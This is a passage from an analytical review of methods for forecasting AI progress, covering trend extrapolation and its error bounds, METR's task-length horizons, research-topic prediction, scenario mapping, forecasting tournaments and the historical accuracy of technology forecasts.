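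Other people have since done several of the things the agenda recommended, though it is hard to show that the agenda was the reason. It recommended studies of forecasts five to ten years ahead, preferably with skilled forecasters who had a proven record and would stay in the group for future rounds. The Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel is close to this, and its questions about 2030 will provide the first real test of forecasts that far ahead.

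The agenda also called for a shared repository of data on every proposed indicator of AI progress. Epoch AI now provides much of this for compute and benchmarks. The proposed repository would also include social indicators, which are further from Epoch AI's main concerns.

Charlie Giattino, who also co-wrote the agenda, worked with researchers from the Centre for the Governance of AI on a large survey of machine-learning researchers, which Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) also titled *Forecasting AI Progress*. Bergal and colleagues report a grant of almost $100,000 to Noemi Dreksler, who worked on that survey, for two years of public and expert surveys on AI governance and forecasting. Her application covered a survey of economists and mentioned policymakers as a possible later group. A survey of policymakers could answer the agenda's question about which forecasts are useful to them,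 if it included questions about forecasts as well as AI.

Money has also gone to a forecasting tournament, a method that the panel rated poorly. Open Philanthropy recommended a $121,124 contract for Hypermind, a forecasting company, to run a tournament on AI development with the prediction platform Metaculus. The tournament still fits the agenda's advice on what to forecast, because its topics were measurable quantities in hardware, benchmark performance, research trends and economic effects.

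One of the cheapest proposals was an experiment with doctoral students in AI. Some would form a Delphi panel and others would answer a survey and sit for interviews, all on questions already open on Metaculus. Comparing their scores with those of the Metaculus forecasts would show which method works best on AI questions, since most existing comparisons use trivia or other fields. Using students was meant to avoid tiring out the small pool of real experts with clumsy surveys, which might make them refuse to help with later studies. But students may know less than experts, so a method that helps students might help less with people who have more knowledge to pool.

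The authors pressed hardest for literature reviews. They wanted a full review of forecasting methods relevant to AI, which they said was beyond the scope of their paper, and smaller reviews of most of the topics on the list. Reviews need little money or prior knowledge, so they advised newcomers to begin with one and asked anyone who finished one to let them know. They also claimed that the panel had rated literature reviews the most feasible method. In their table, expert adjustment of forecasts scored higher, at 4.60 against 4.43, but the difference is too small to affect the advice.

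Researchers have only partly met this request. Alon's 2025 review in *Futures* covers only Delphi studies of AI's future, one method among many. The RAND review by Sarma and colleagues is much broader, but they state that it is not a systematic review, which would search the literature by fixed rules so that others could repeat the search. They add that a more systematic treatment "would be a valuable contribution". Gruetzemacher and his co-authors used almost the same words in 2020 to describe the review they hoped someone would write.

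The gap may have lasted because the material is scattered. Standard methods for systematic reviews rely on databases of journal articles, but much of the work on AI timelines is on blogs and forums, and some is not public. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noted that significant work on mapping how AI might develop circulated only in shared online documents. A reviewer who searched only journals would miss most of the compute-centred models, but other researchers could not be expected to repeat a search that included private documents. A workable review would probably have to cover journals and a fixed list of public forums and research groups, even though this would leave out some of the field's thinking.

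## Extrapolating trends and choosing indicators

The 2021 agenda's panel rated trend extrapolation highly. Researchers have tested the method on thousands of past cases, but none was about AI.

### Testing extrapolation on past technologies

The usual test is hindcasting, in which a researcher picks a year in the past, makes a forecast using only the data up to then, and compares it with what happened. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) did this for 62 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, aluminium and beer, with between 10 and 39 years of annual data on each. It forecast inflation-adjusted unit cost, since few other measures apply to technologies this different.

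They compared six formulas. The best known is a general version of Moore's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year. Under Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aeroplanes in 1936, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. If *t* is time and *x* is total production so far, then

Moore's law: cost = *A* × e^(−*at*)

Wright's law: cost = *B* × *x*^(−*b*).

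Wright's law gave the best hindcasts, with Moore's law close behind. A formula that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast so erratically that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison, which shows that a good fit does not guarantee good forecasts. The differences between technologies were about ten times as large as the differences between formulas.

The two laws performed alike because production of almost every technology grew exponentially. If *x* = e^(*gt*), Wright's law becomes cost = *B* × e^(−*bgt*), which is Moore's law with *a* = *bg*. If production suddenly grew faster, Wright's law would predict a steeper fall in cost, while Moore's law would predict the same rate of decline as before, but the database had too few such cases to show which is right. An AI forecaster can likewise extend a trend over time or over the amount of compute used. Compute-centred models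 extend it over compute, and the two approaches will give different dates if growth in compute spending slows.

### How far off a forecast is likely to be

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the errors of a simple extrapolation should be. *Research Policy* published the article in 2016. Let *y* be the natural logarithm of the measure. They assume that

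*y*(*t*) = *y*(*t* − 1) + *μ* + *n*(*t*),

where *μ* is the average yearly change and *n*(*t*) is a random shock with standard deviation *K*. Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. Its shocks are permanent. If a shortage raises the price of solar panels by a fifth, a forecaster using a fitted trend line expects the price to return to the line, whereas one using a random walk carries on from the new price.

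To forecast *τ* years ahead, she takes the latest value and adds *τ* times the average yearly change over the past *m* years. She can go wrong in two ways. New shocks will accumulate, which contributes *τK*² to the variance of the error. Her estimate of *μ* is also imperfect, with a variance of *K*²/*m*, and this mistake grows with every year she projects it, contributing *τ*²*K*²/*m*. Together,

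error variance ≈ *K*²(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*).

Suppose *K* is 0.5, which lies between Farmer and Lafond's figures for memory chips (0.38) and DNA sequencing (0.83). With ten years of data and a forecast ten years ahead, the variance is 0.25 × (10 + 10) = 5. The standard deviation is therefore about 2.2 in natural logarithms, or a factor of about 9. The true value would lie between a ninth of the forecast and nine times it roughly two-thirds of the time.

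Even that estimate is too optimistic. The forecaster has to estimate *K* from the same ten years, so Farmer and Lafond multiply the variance by (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3), which raises the standard deviation to 2.5. They also found that shocks tend to persist, so an unusually good year is often followed by another. Correcting for persistence alone, using the autocorrelation parameter that best matched their data (0.63), gives a standard deviation of about 3.0, and making both corrections gives 3.4. The likely error is then a factor of nearly 30, although the correction for persistence is only approximate with so few years of data.

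Farmer and Lafond tested the method on 53 technologies, making 6,391 hindcasts up to 20 years ahead, each based on only six years of prices. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the corrected formula predicted. When the formula left out persistence, it predicted squared errors about half as large as the real ones. Longer price histories made the forecasts more accurate. In forecasts more than about eleven years ahead, progress tended to be a little slower than predicted, though far fewer technologies had records long enough to check this.

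Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record, including nuclear power, whose costs rose. Someone forecasting partway through one of those records would not have known to exclude it. The hindcasts therefore measure the forecast errors for technologies that kept improving, but give little idea of how often improvement stops, which matters for forecasting AI.

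If improvement continues, a large error in the predicted cost can mean a fairly small error in the predicted date. Faster-improving technologies were also noisier, and on Farmer and Lafond's fitted line a *K* of 0.5 corresponds to costs that nearly halve every year. At that pace, a factor of 9 is about three and a half years of progress, and a factor of 30 is a little over five. A minister who wants to know when a price will reach a certain level could plan around errors of that size.

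### From an indicator to advanced AI

Forecasters of AGI have no equivalent of the chess rating, so they extrapolate an indicator, such as a benchmark score, and then judge what a given value of it would imply. If *S* means that AI passes some demanding benchmark by 2035, then

P(AGI by 2035) = P(*S*) × P(AGI by 2035 | *S*) + P(not *S*) × P(AGI by 2035 | not *S*).

Suppose a forecaster is 90 per cent sure that AI will pass a benchmark. She thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of AGI by 2035 if AI passes and a 5 per cent chance if it doesn't, so her overall probability is 27.5 per cent. Becoming certain that AI will pass would raise it only to 30 per cent. If she instead decided that passing implied a 60 per cent chance of AGI by 2035, her overall probability would almost double to 54.5 per cent.

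Hindcasts can help with P(*S*), because there are decades of similar trends to test. They can't help much with the link to AGI, since nobody has seen an indicator reach the value at which AGI arrived. A method could therefore forecast benchmarks very well and still forecast AGI poorly. Gruetzemacher and colleagues considered how to evaluate overall progress perhaps the most important and most difficult question in AI forecasting. The efforts they thought most significant combined many indicators, but any combination needs weights, and choosing them requires a judgment about what matters for general intelligence.

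### What benchmark scores leave out

A benchmark score usually measures how well a system did but not the resources it used. In *Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress*, Martínez-Plumed, Avin and colleagues (2018) list what these scores omit, including data, expert knowledge, human oversight, computing and development time. They propose counting something as an advance if it expands the "Pareto surface", the set of systems that no other system matches or beats on every dimension.

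For example, suppose the best program solves 90 per cent of a set of problems at $100 each. A new program that solves 85 per cent at $1 each expands the surface, even though it would not top a leaderboard, because no other program solves as many problems for as little money. A third program that solves 80 per cent at $2 each does not expand the surface, because the second solves more for less. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues applied the idea to DeepMind's Alpha programs, such as AlphaGo, and to systems that play Atari games.

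This is an improvement for anyone forecasting HLMI as Grace defines it, because that definition includes cost. A rising score may also show only that developers are spending more per problem. But a surface with eight or nine dimensions is hard to extrapolate, and developers seldom publish figures for dimensions such as human oversight. The team spanned both literatures. José Hernández-Orallo and Fernando Martínez-Plumed worked on AI evaluation in Valencia, and their co-authors came from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, both close to effective altruism.

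Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo have also applied technology readiness levels to AI. Engineers use these nine levels to describe how close a technology is to routine use, from basic research at level 1 to proven operation at level 9. *RAIL* (2026), which presents an automatic classifier for AI readiness, credits Martínez-Plumed and colleagues with observing that readiness trades off against generality. A driverless taxi confined to a few mapped districts might be at level 9 while a car that can drive anywhere is still at level 3 or 4. Assessing the readiness of self-driving therefore requires specifying where the car must drive.

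The original approach plots readiness against generality, so a forecaster can see whether developers are improving a technology or just narrowing the range of tasks it handles. *RAIL* replaces the plot with a single level from 1 to 9, fixing the scope first and choosing the lower level in doubtful cases. That makes systems easier to sort, but the plot seems more useful for forecasting AGI because generality is the part in dispute. Neither version's levels can be extrapolated like prices, since moving from level 3 to level 4 may not take the same effort as moving from 8 to 9.

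### Mining papers and patents

Tech mining draws its indicators from research activity, such as patents. Farmer and Lafond cite Benson and Magee, who used patent data to explain why some technologies improve faster than others. Farmer and Lafond expected that adding data on patents and research spending to price data would improve forecasts.

Counting papers is harder in AI. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020), a workshop report, describes disagreement about which papers count as AI, since much of the research overlaps with other fields. Participants also wanted an automatic way to separate papers with new ideas from papers that extend old ones. Without one, a breakthrough and a minor variation count equally. In the data collected for *Predicting the Future of AI with AI* (Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues, 2022), the number of AI papers per month was doubling roughly every 23 months, but this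 doesn't show that AI's abilities were doubling at that rate.

In a 2023 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Krenn and colleagues tried to predict the content of research instead of its volume. They extracted 64,719 concepts, such as "neural network" and "decision tree", from the titles and abstracts of 143,000 AI papers posted between 1992 and 2020. They linked two concepts whenever a paper mentioned both, which gave nearly 18 million links. The task was to predict which unlinked pairs would become linked within one, three or five years.

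They compared ten methods, several of them from a 2021 competition, by having each rank 10 million unlinked pairs. They measured accuracy by the "area under the curve" (AUC), the chance that a method ranks a random pair that did become linked above one that didn't. Guessing scores 50 per cent. The best methods reached 93 per cent for pairs that appeared together at least once, and over 99.5 per cent for those that did so in three or more papers.

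These figures are impressive, but even with an AUC of 93 per cent, most of the predicted links could be wrong, because only 1 to 3 per cent of the pairs became linked. Suppose the share is 2 per cent, or 200,000 pairs. A ranking with this AUC might identify 80 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 10 per cent of the rest. That would give 160,000 correct predictions and 980,000 wrong ones. About one in seven would come true, which is still seven times better than picking pairs at random.

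Much of the success probably comes from predicting that popular concepts will gain more links. Two simple statistical rules did nearly as well as some of the learning methods. One used the number of links each concept already had, and the other used the number of neighbours two concepts shared. A forecaster could often be right by predicting that "deep learning" will appear with almost every other concept, but would learn little about where AI is going. The method also works only with concepts already on the list, so it could not have predicted a technique that nobody had named.

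*Forecasting high-impact research topics via machine learning on evolving knowledge graphs* (Gu and Krenn, 2024), a later paper by one of the same researchers, shows how much harder it is to predict which research will matter. Gu and Krenn trained a model to predict which new pairs of concepts in optics and quantum physics would attract many citations within three years. Its AUC was above 0.9 in most tests. But most pairs get no citations because nobody joins them, so the model could score well just by predicting which pairs would be joined. When Gu and Krenn considered only pairs that researchers did join, and tested how well the model separated those with at least 100 citations from those with five or fewer, the AUC on later data fell to around 0.67. The model ranked the pair "renewable energy" and "cancer cell" highest, which Gu and Krenn call a very high-risk bet.

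Researchers have since tried to make these forecasts account for what the concepts mean and how they relate. *Predicting New Research Directions in Materials Science using Large Language Models* (2025) used a language model to extract the concepts, and found that adding information about their meaning improved the predictions. A link shows only that two concepts appear in the same paper, so *SCoR* (2026) also predicts whether they will have a real scientific relation and what kind, such as whether one technique will replace the other or be combined with it. Replacement is much more interesting than combination to someone forecasting AI progress.

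Other groups have language models write out the forecasts. *PreScience* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses about 98,000 AI papers from October 2023 to September 2025. In one task, a model sees the earlier work that most influenced a real paper and has to predict the paper's title and abstract. An automatic judge scores the similarity from 1 to 10. GPT-5 averaged 5.64, while submitting one of the influential earlier papers unchanged scored 4.31. The margin is small, especially since the model was shown which earlier work the future paper would build on, which real forecasters don't know. The judge was also a version of GPT-5. The data also include a task closer to trend forecasting, predicting how the shares of 202 research topics will change from one year to the next.

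Vagueness is a problem for all such tests, because a forecast as broad as "Researchers will study how to make agents more reliable" is bound to match some later paper. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) let models propose up to five ideas for each of 624 cases and checked them against later papers. Qwen2.5, an older open model, did better than GPT-4.1, but it also made broader forecasts, and Li and colleagues could not tell how much of its advantage came from that.

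Even a perfect forecast of research topics would only predict what researchers will study. A funder could use it to spot a growing field years early, but inferring what machines will be able to do would still require judgment.

### METR's task-length series

The most discussed indicator of general AI ability in 2026 comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software and research, and runs AI models on the same tasks. It then estimates each model's "50 per cent time horizon", which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. In simplified form, if *h* is the horizon and *t* is how long a task takes a person,

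P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *β* measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half.

The horizon has grown roughly exponentially, so forecasters summarise the trend by its doubling time. METR first estimated this at about seven months. In January 2026 it enlarged its set of tasks and removed some flawed ones. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports a doubling time since 2024 of 109 days with the old tasks and 89 with the new. A forum post, *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*, gives doubling times since 2023 of 165 days with the old tasks and 131 with the new. It lists the horizon of the top model, Claude Opus 4.5, as 5 hours 20 minutes with the new tasks.

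The table extends each trend from that horizon to tasks that take a person a working month (167 hours) or a working year (2,000 hours).

| Years fitted | Tasks | Doubling time | Months until a one-month horizon | Months until a one-year horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | Old | About 7 months | 35 | 60 |
| From 2023 | Old | 165 days | 27 | 46 |
| From 2023 | New | 131 days | 21 | 37 |
| From 2024 | Old | 109 days | 18 | 31 |
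| From 2024 | New | 89 days | 15 | 25 |

The choice of starting year makes the most difference. Fitting the whole series puts a one-year horizon almost three years later than starting in 2024 and using the new tasks. Changing the tasks matters less, but still moves the later date by six to nine months. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and so reflect a slightly different trend.

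The argument for starting in 2024 is that progress really did speed up, so older data would mislead. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, another forum post, points out that METR had only six data points when it first suggested a speed-up. More models have come out since, but if the horizon behaves like a random walk, the precision of the estimated average rate depends on the length of time covered, and extra releases within the same two years add little. By Farmer and Lafond's formula, a three-year forecast has a standard deviation about a third larger with two years of data than with seven. Longer histories also gave better forecasts in their hindcasts. Fitting only the years since 2024 assumes that AI's trend has changed in a way that the trends of most technologies Farmer and Lafond studied did not, and that the change will last.

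*METR time horizons now 10x year* argues that the recent pace of growth is unlikely to last. The post attributes this pace to reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding successful attempts, and predicts slower progress in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a sizeable share of spending on compute. Developers can quickly increase spending on something that is a small part of their budget, but once it is a large part, it can grow only about as fast as the whole budget. The post still says the current rate suggests a median of three years until AGI. That estimate depends on how far success at METR's tasks carries over to other work. A long time horizon would mean only an even chance of success at long tasks, mostly ones done on a computer, which falls well short of high-level machine intelligence.

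### What happens when a measure runs out

In 2026 the best models became too capable for METR's tasks to measure reliably. METR warns on *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it tracks the series, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current set of tasks. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May, had a horizon of at least 16 hours.

To locate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model usually completes and tasks that it usually fails. Suppose the longest tasks take 16 hours and a model completes three-quarters of them. Its horizon must be longer than 16 hours, but without longer tasks, the estimate depends on *β*. In the formula above, the horizon is 48 hours if *β* is 1, 33 hours if it is 1.5, and 77 hours if it is 0.7. A few flawed or lucky results on the hardest tasks could change the estimate just as much.

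METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) confirms that the results became more sensitive to choices in the analysis as METR ran out of tasks hard enough for recent models. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a technique that pulls an estimate towards a default value when there is little data. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent and affected older models less. This has little effect on forecast dates, because at a doubling time of 131 days a fall of 20 per cent equals about six weeks of progress. Uncertainty about whether a horizon is 33 or 77 hours matters more, because the difference equals more than five months of progress.

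Most benchmarks have a simpler form of the same problem, because no score can exceed 100 per cent. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. A score that levels off at 95 per cent may mean that progress has slowed, that the last questions are much harder, or that 5 per cent of the answer key is wrong. Chess ratings had no such limit, because stronger programs could always play each other.

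Forecasters usually respond by moving to a harder test, but then they have to join two series that measure slightly different things, as METR did in January. Longer tasks also take longer to prepare, because someone has to complete each one to measure how long it takes. If the longest tasks in a new set took 16 times as long as the best model's current horizon, and the horizon doubled every 131 days, it would reach the length of those tasks in about 17 months.

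## Scenario mapping and methods that combine data with judgment

Trend extrapolation works only for abilities that somebody already measures. It cannot predict which new ability will matter next, or how governments and companies will react to it. Planners usually turn to scenario analysis for those questions. A scenario is a coherent account of how the future could unfold, and planners normally write several different ones.

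A probability forecast gives the chance that a stated event will happen by a stated date. A scenario need not be likely, and in the most common version of the method, which Royal Dutch Shell made famous in the 1970s, scenarios are not given probabilities. A forecast of a 30 per cent chance that AI will be able to run most call centres by 2030, for example, would help officials in a labour ministry decide how much to spend on retraining. To test whether the retraining scheme would work, they might write one scenario in which firms dismiss their staff within a year and another in which a new law requires a human on every call. If the scheme fails in the first scenario, that is useful to know even if the scenario is improbable.

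Some versions do use numbers. In trend-impact analysis, a forecaster extrapolates a trend and then adjusts it for events that could change it. If she expects a country's AI investment to reach $100 billion, but sees a 20 per cent chance of a trade ban that would halve it, her average forecast falls to $90 billion. Cross-impact analysis also accounts for how events affect each other, such as a war that makes the ban more likely.

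Sarma and colleagues think scenarios may be especially useful for changes that break with a trend. They say the same of science fiction, since its writers explored cyberspace and the attention economy before either existed. These examples are weaker evidence than they seem, because they leave out the stories that did not come true.

### From a map of technologies to a date

Gruetzemacher (2019), in *A Holistic Framework for Forecasting Transformative AI*, tried to join scenarios to probability forecasts. He thought dates alone were a poor way to forecast AI, which might come from a single algorithm or from many components put together. His framework, which appeared in *Big Data and Cognitive Computing*, has four main steps:

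1. The forecasters map possible paths to transformative AI. They collect trends and data on publications, interview and survey experts, and draw a network in which each node is a possible technology and each arrow means that one technology would help to bring about another. They can also hold workshops. In a typical series, participants think of several hundred possibilities and keep 30 to 50. The final map would usually have between six and twenty nodes.
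2. They derive near-term targets from the map. The nodes at its edge are technologies close enough for ordinary forecasting methods, and the forecasters turn these into questions with clear answers.
3. They forecast those targets. A Delphi panel, a prediction market or a group of superforecasters gives a range of dates for each one, with probabilities. Experts judge how strongly each technology contributes to the next. A computer then draws dates at random many times and works out when the later technologies would follow, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation.
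4. They revise the map, perhaps once a year, using the latest data and the experts' comments, and choose new targets.

Gruetzemacher calls the central procedure "judgmental distillation mapping". Its results also go to planners, who add political and economic considerations. The planners produce three or four broad scenarios for the public and a more detailed network that they might keep private.

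The framework addresses a weakness of surveys. A respondent who gives a date for AGI has to combine dozens of judgments in her head, and nobody else can see where she went wrong. On a map, two experts whose dates differ by thirty years can find the arrow they disagree about. But the people running the exercise have to merge all the interviews into one map, and Gruetzemacher acknowledges that this leaves a lot to their judgment. Two teams could draw quite different maps from the same interviews.

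### One path worked through

The best models now succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person a working day or more. Suppose experts think that, to do research unaided, AI must also be able to complete software projects that take a person a month and reliably notice its own mistakes. The milestone of unaided research needs a definition that a judge can apply. For example, an AI system working without human help might have to answer 20 unpublished questions from machine-learning researchers, who must accept at least 15 of the answers.

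Suppose also that each ability is equally likely to arrive in any of three years. If AI can pass the test as soon as it has both abilities, the milestone arrives in the later of the two years:

| | Notices mistakes in 2028 | Notices mistakes in 2029 | Notices mistakes in 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long projects in 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2032 |
| Month-long projects in 2028 | 2028 | 2029 | 2032 |
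| Month-long projects in 2030 | 2030 | 2030 | 2032 |

If the two abilities are independent, all nine combinations are equally likely and the median date is 2030. The median dates for the individual abilities are 2028 and 2029, so a forecaster who took the later median would be a year too early. But if the same advances drive both abilities, the abilities will tend to arrive early together or late together. In the extreme case, only the three combinations on the diagonal are possible, and the median is 2029.

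As a near-term target, the forecasters could ask whether an AI system will find 80 per cent of the errors planted in 50 research programs by the end of 2027. If none does, the experts might change their dates for noticing mistakes to 2029, 2032 and 2034, which would move the milestone's median from 2030 to 2032. They might also add test-writing to the map as a new node if systems fail because they cannot write good tests for their own work.

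Forecasters can use the near-term target to check only the first part of the path. An AI system could find every planted error and still be bad at research, and forecasters wouldn't discover that the map was incomplete until much later.

### What happened to the framework

Gruetzemacher proposed testing the framework on targets one to three years ahead. If its forecasts were no better than those from existing methods, he wanted evaluators to also consider its benefits for planning. Considering those benefits is reasonable, but it makes the framework hard to refute.

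In his 2020 dissertation, which has the same title as the expert survey *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher claimed to give the first demonstration of a holistic framework in any field. He combined a survey, interviews, an analysis of publications and a Delphi study, and produced forecasts with two of these techniques. The 2021 research agenda was based on the same Delphi study. Yet he and his colleagues wrote in the agenda's preprint, released a month after the dissertation, that such frameworks had "yet to be demonstrated in practice". Perhaps he had tried out the parts without completing the cycle of forecasting, checking and revising. A demonstration in 2020 could not have shown that the forecasts were accurate. The agenda's panel scored hybrid methods above all others, but there was very little evidence on how well they worked for AI.

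At an earlier mapping workshop, in 2009, researchers tried to draw a roadmap to human-level AI by placing milestones on a grid of individual ability against social and cultural engagement. The organisers were disappointed that no straightforward route emerged. Ten years later, Gruetzemacher thought AI had arguably reached at least half of the milestones, citing Gruetzemacher and Paradice (2019), *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI*. The remaining milestones may be much harder.

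### Rewarding good questions

In an ordinary forecasting tournament, the organisers choose the questions and participants compete to answer them accurately. In *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), Tetlock considered a next generation of tournaments that would test the competing views behind policy debates. In 2017 he proposed "full-inference-cycle tournaments" to the US intelligence research agency IARPA, which did not fund them. Gruetzemacher and colleagues knew of no other design that met their criteria for a holistic framework.

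*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) sets out a similar plan in detail. Participants would earn credit for good questions, explanations and policy ideas as well as for accurate forecasts. Teams would arrange their questions in a "conditional tree", in which the answer to an early question affects the forecasts for later ones.

In their invented example, one tree begins with the question of whether AI will score above 70 per cent on a programming benchmark by 2030. If it does, the tree's probabilities imply about a 13 per cent chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070, and if it does not, about 1 per cent. A second tree begins with whether the Boston Red Sox will win the World Series. The answer to that question does not help forecast a catastrophe, because the chance is about 9 per cent on both branches.

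Karger and colleagues score questions with an "Evidence Ratio". If *A* is the early event and *X* the later one, then

Evidence Ratio = |mean P(*X* | *A*) − mean P(*X* | not *A*)| / (*ε* + *s*),

where the means are across forecasters, *s* is the average of the standard deviations on the two branches, and *ε* is a constant. Suppose forecasters give *X* an average of 20 per cent if *A* happens and 5 per cent if it does not, with standard deviations of 6 and 4 points. Ignoring *ε*, the ratio is 15/5, or 3. A high ratio means that the answer would change people's minds a lot and that they largely agree on how.

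This gives forecasters a rule for choosing near-term targets, which Gruetzemacher's framework leaves mostly to judgment. But the ratio measures only how informative forecasters *believe* a question to be, and they may all be wrong. It also ignores the probability of *A*. Karger and colleagues point out that a Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would greatly raise fears of human extinction but is very unlikely, while a naval skirmish is much more likely but would barely change those fears. The best questions are about events somewhere between these two in likelihood and effect.

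For questions that will take decades to settle, each team would predict the median answer of another team of skilled forecasters, so the organisers could score everyone within days. The method rewards careful thought if each team expects the other to seek the truth, but Karger and colleagues concede that the teams may agree because they share a misconception.

Teams would also try to persuade each other. An explanation would earn credit only if it improved the other team's Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). If an explanation moved a forecast from 60 to 80 per cent and the event then happened, the score would improve from 0.16 to 0.04. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tried out this part of the design, and its two groups stayed divided over AI.

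Recent evidence supports the simpler idea of breaking questions into parts. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse et al., 2026) describes a system that writes and resolves forecasting questions automatically. Breaking its questions down improved the average Brier score by 6 per cent, from 0.141 to 0.132. A chain of several uncertain steps towards transformative AI would be a much harder test of this approach.

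### Playing out decisions

Maps of technologies leave out people's reactions. A map might show a powerful system arriving in 2030 without accounting for a rival government that could try to stop the project in 2029. Role-play includes these reactions by having people act as the decision-makers. Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2019), in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, developed a game for this purpose with researchers in AI strategy. They hoped it would reveal important decision points and research gaps, and educate the players.

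*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* draws on facilitators' experience of 43 sessions of a later version of the game, held over four years. The facilitators report that races to build AI were destabilising and that international cooperation was crucial for avoiding catastrophe. These lessons are plausible, but the rules may have produced them, because races will usually end badly in a game where haste makes AI dangerous.

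The 2021 agenda's panel gave role-play 2.91 out of 5 for importance, the second-lowest score of the 29 methods, though it thought role-play was easy to do. Scenario analysis got 3.59, close to the average. The panel was rating methods for forecasting, and a game that leads to poor forecasts could still be good training for officials who may face similar choices.

### Canaries

In *Artificial Canaries* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone propose asking experts to draw a causal map of milestones. Researchers then use the map to find milestones that would give early warning of a larger change, as canaries once warned miners of bad air. A milestone with many arrows leading out of it is a natural choice. For example, if experts thought that automated research, medicine and law all depended on AI noticing its own mistakes, that ability would make a good canary.

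Officials can decide now what they will do when AI reaches a canary, even if they have no idea when that will be. Cremer and Whittlestone illustrate the method with two cases, harms from language models and progress towards HLMI. These cases show how to choose canaries, but not whether the warnings would come in time. The method is not entirely independent of Gruetzemacher's, since he thanks Cremer for her help with his article.

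Canaries, or milestones meant to give early warning of dangerous AI, are of little use unless people agree beforehand on what reaching them would mean. *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* summarises an article that suggested three: AI that formulates its own learning problems, fully autonomous driving, and conversation systems that can answer complex queries. Chatbots now answer complex queries for millions of people every day, yet people still disagree about whether dangerous AI is near.

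### The trouble with vivid stories

The main objection to scenarios is that a detailed story feels more likely than a vague one, although adding a detail can never make a story more likely (P(*A* and *B*) ≤ P(*A*)). In a 1983 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some people to estimate the probability of a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than a thousand people, and asked others about an earthquake in California that caused such a flood. The second group gave higher probabilities, even though the first question covered every flood in the second. In a discussion published by Edge, Tetlock described learning to recognise this kind of mistake as an important part of training forecasters.

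Scenarios about AI usually have many steps. If a scenario has five, and each has an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before, the whole scenario has a 33 per cent chance of coming true. *AI 2027* (2025), which drew on trend extrapolation and tabletop games, shows how readers can mistake a scenario for a forecast. At publication, its authors considered 2027 the most likely single year for the events they described, but their median dates were somewhat later.

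Scenarios are also hard to score. If planners write four scenarios and events resemble parts of two, it is unclear whether the planners were right. Defenders reply that scenarios are for finding questions and preparing decisions, so they shouldn't be scored as predictions.

This is a good defence of the labour ministry's two stories about call centres, but not of the dates that Gruetzemacher's framework produces, which are probability forecasts and need checking like any others. He also hoped that combining scenarios with a rigorous method could "compel lawmakers to act" on recommendations they had previously found implausible. Critics of vivid stories worry about this kind of persuasion if the method is untested.

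Researchers could also test the defence with the randomised trials that Karger and colleagues propose, in which some policymakers see forecasts from well-designed trees and others see an ordinary collection of questions, to find out which group updates its views faster. Policymakers could update quickly towards a wrong view, so such trials should also check whether their views become more accurate.

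Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggested having groups of doctoral students in AI write scenarios about facial recognition, self-driving vehicles and autonomous weapons, looking one or two years ahead. With a small change, this could test whether scenarios help people find good questions. Half the students would write scenarios before listing the questions they thought most important, and the other half would only list questions. Two years later, judges who did not know who had written each list could count how many of the major developments it had covered.

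## How accurate long-range technology and AI forecasts have been

Several researchers have checked old technology forecasts to see which came true. The success rates they found for long-range forecasts vary from 14 per cent to 76 per cent, largely because they chose different forecasts and counted success differently. Far fewer forecasts of advanced AI can be checked, since most of their dates are still in the future.

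### Checking old forecasts against events

The largest effort began when the US Defense Department wanted a baseline for judging new forecasting methods. The Tauri Group, a consultancy that later became part of BryceTech, checked about 300 forecasts. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) presents the results. A forecast counted as a success if the event happened within 30 per cent of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event came between 1997 and 2003. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports that, by this rule, 38 to 39 per cent of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14 per cent of longer ones.

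Of the nine attributes that Fye and colleagues examined, only the forecasting method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference. Quantitative methods were the most accurate. Experts had the most predictions that eventually came true, so the team concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods at predicting when.

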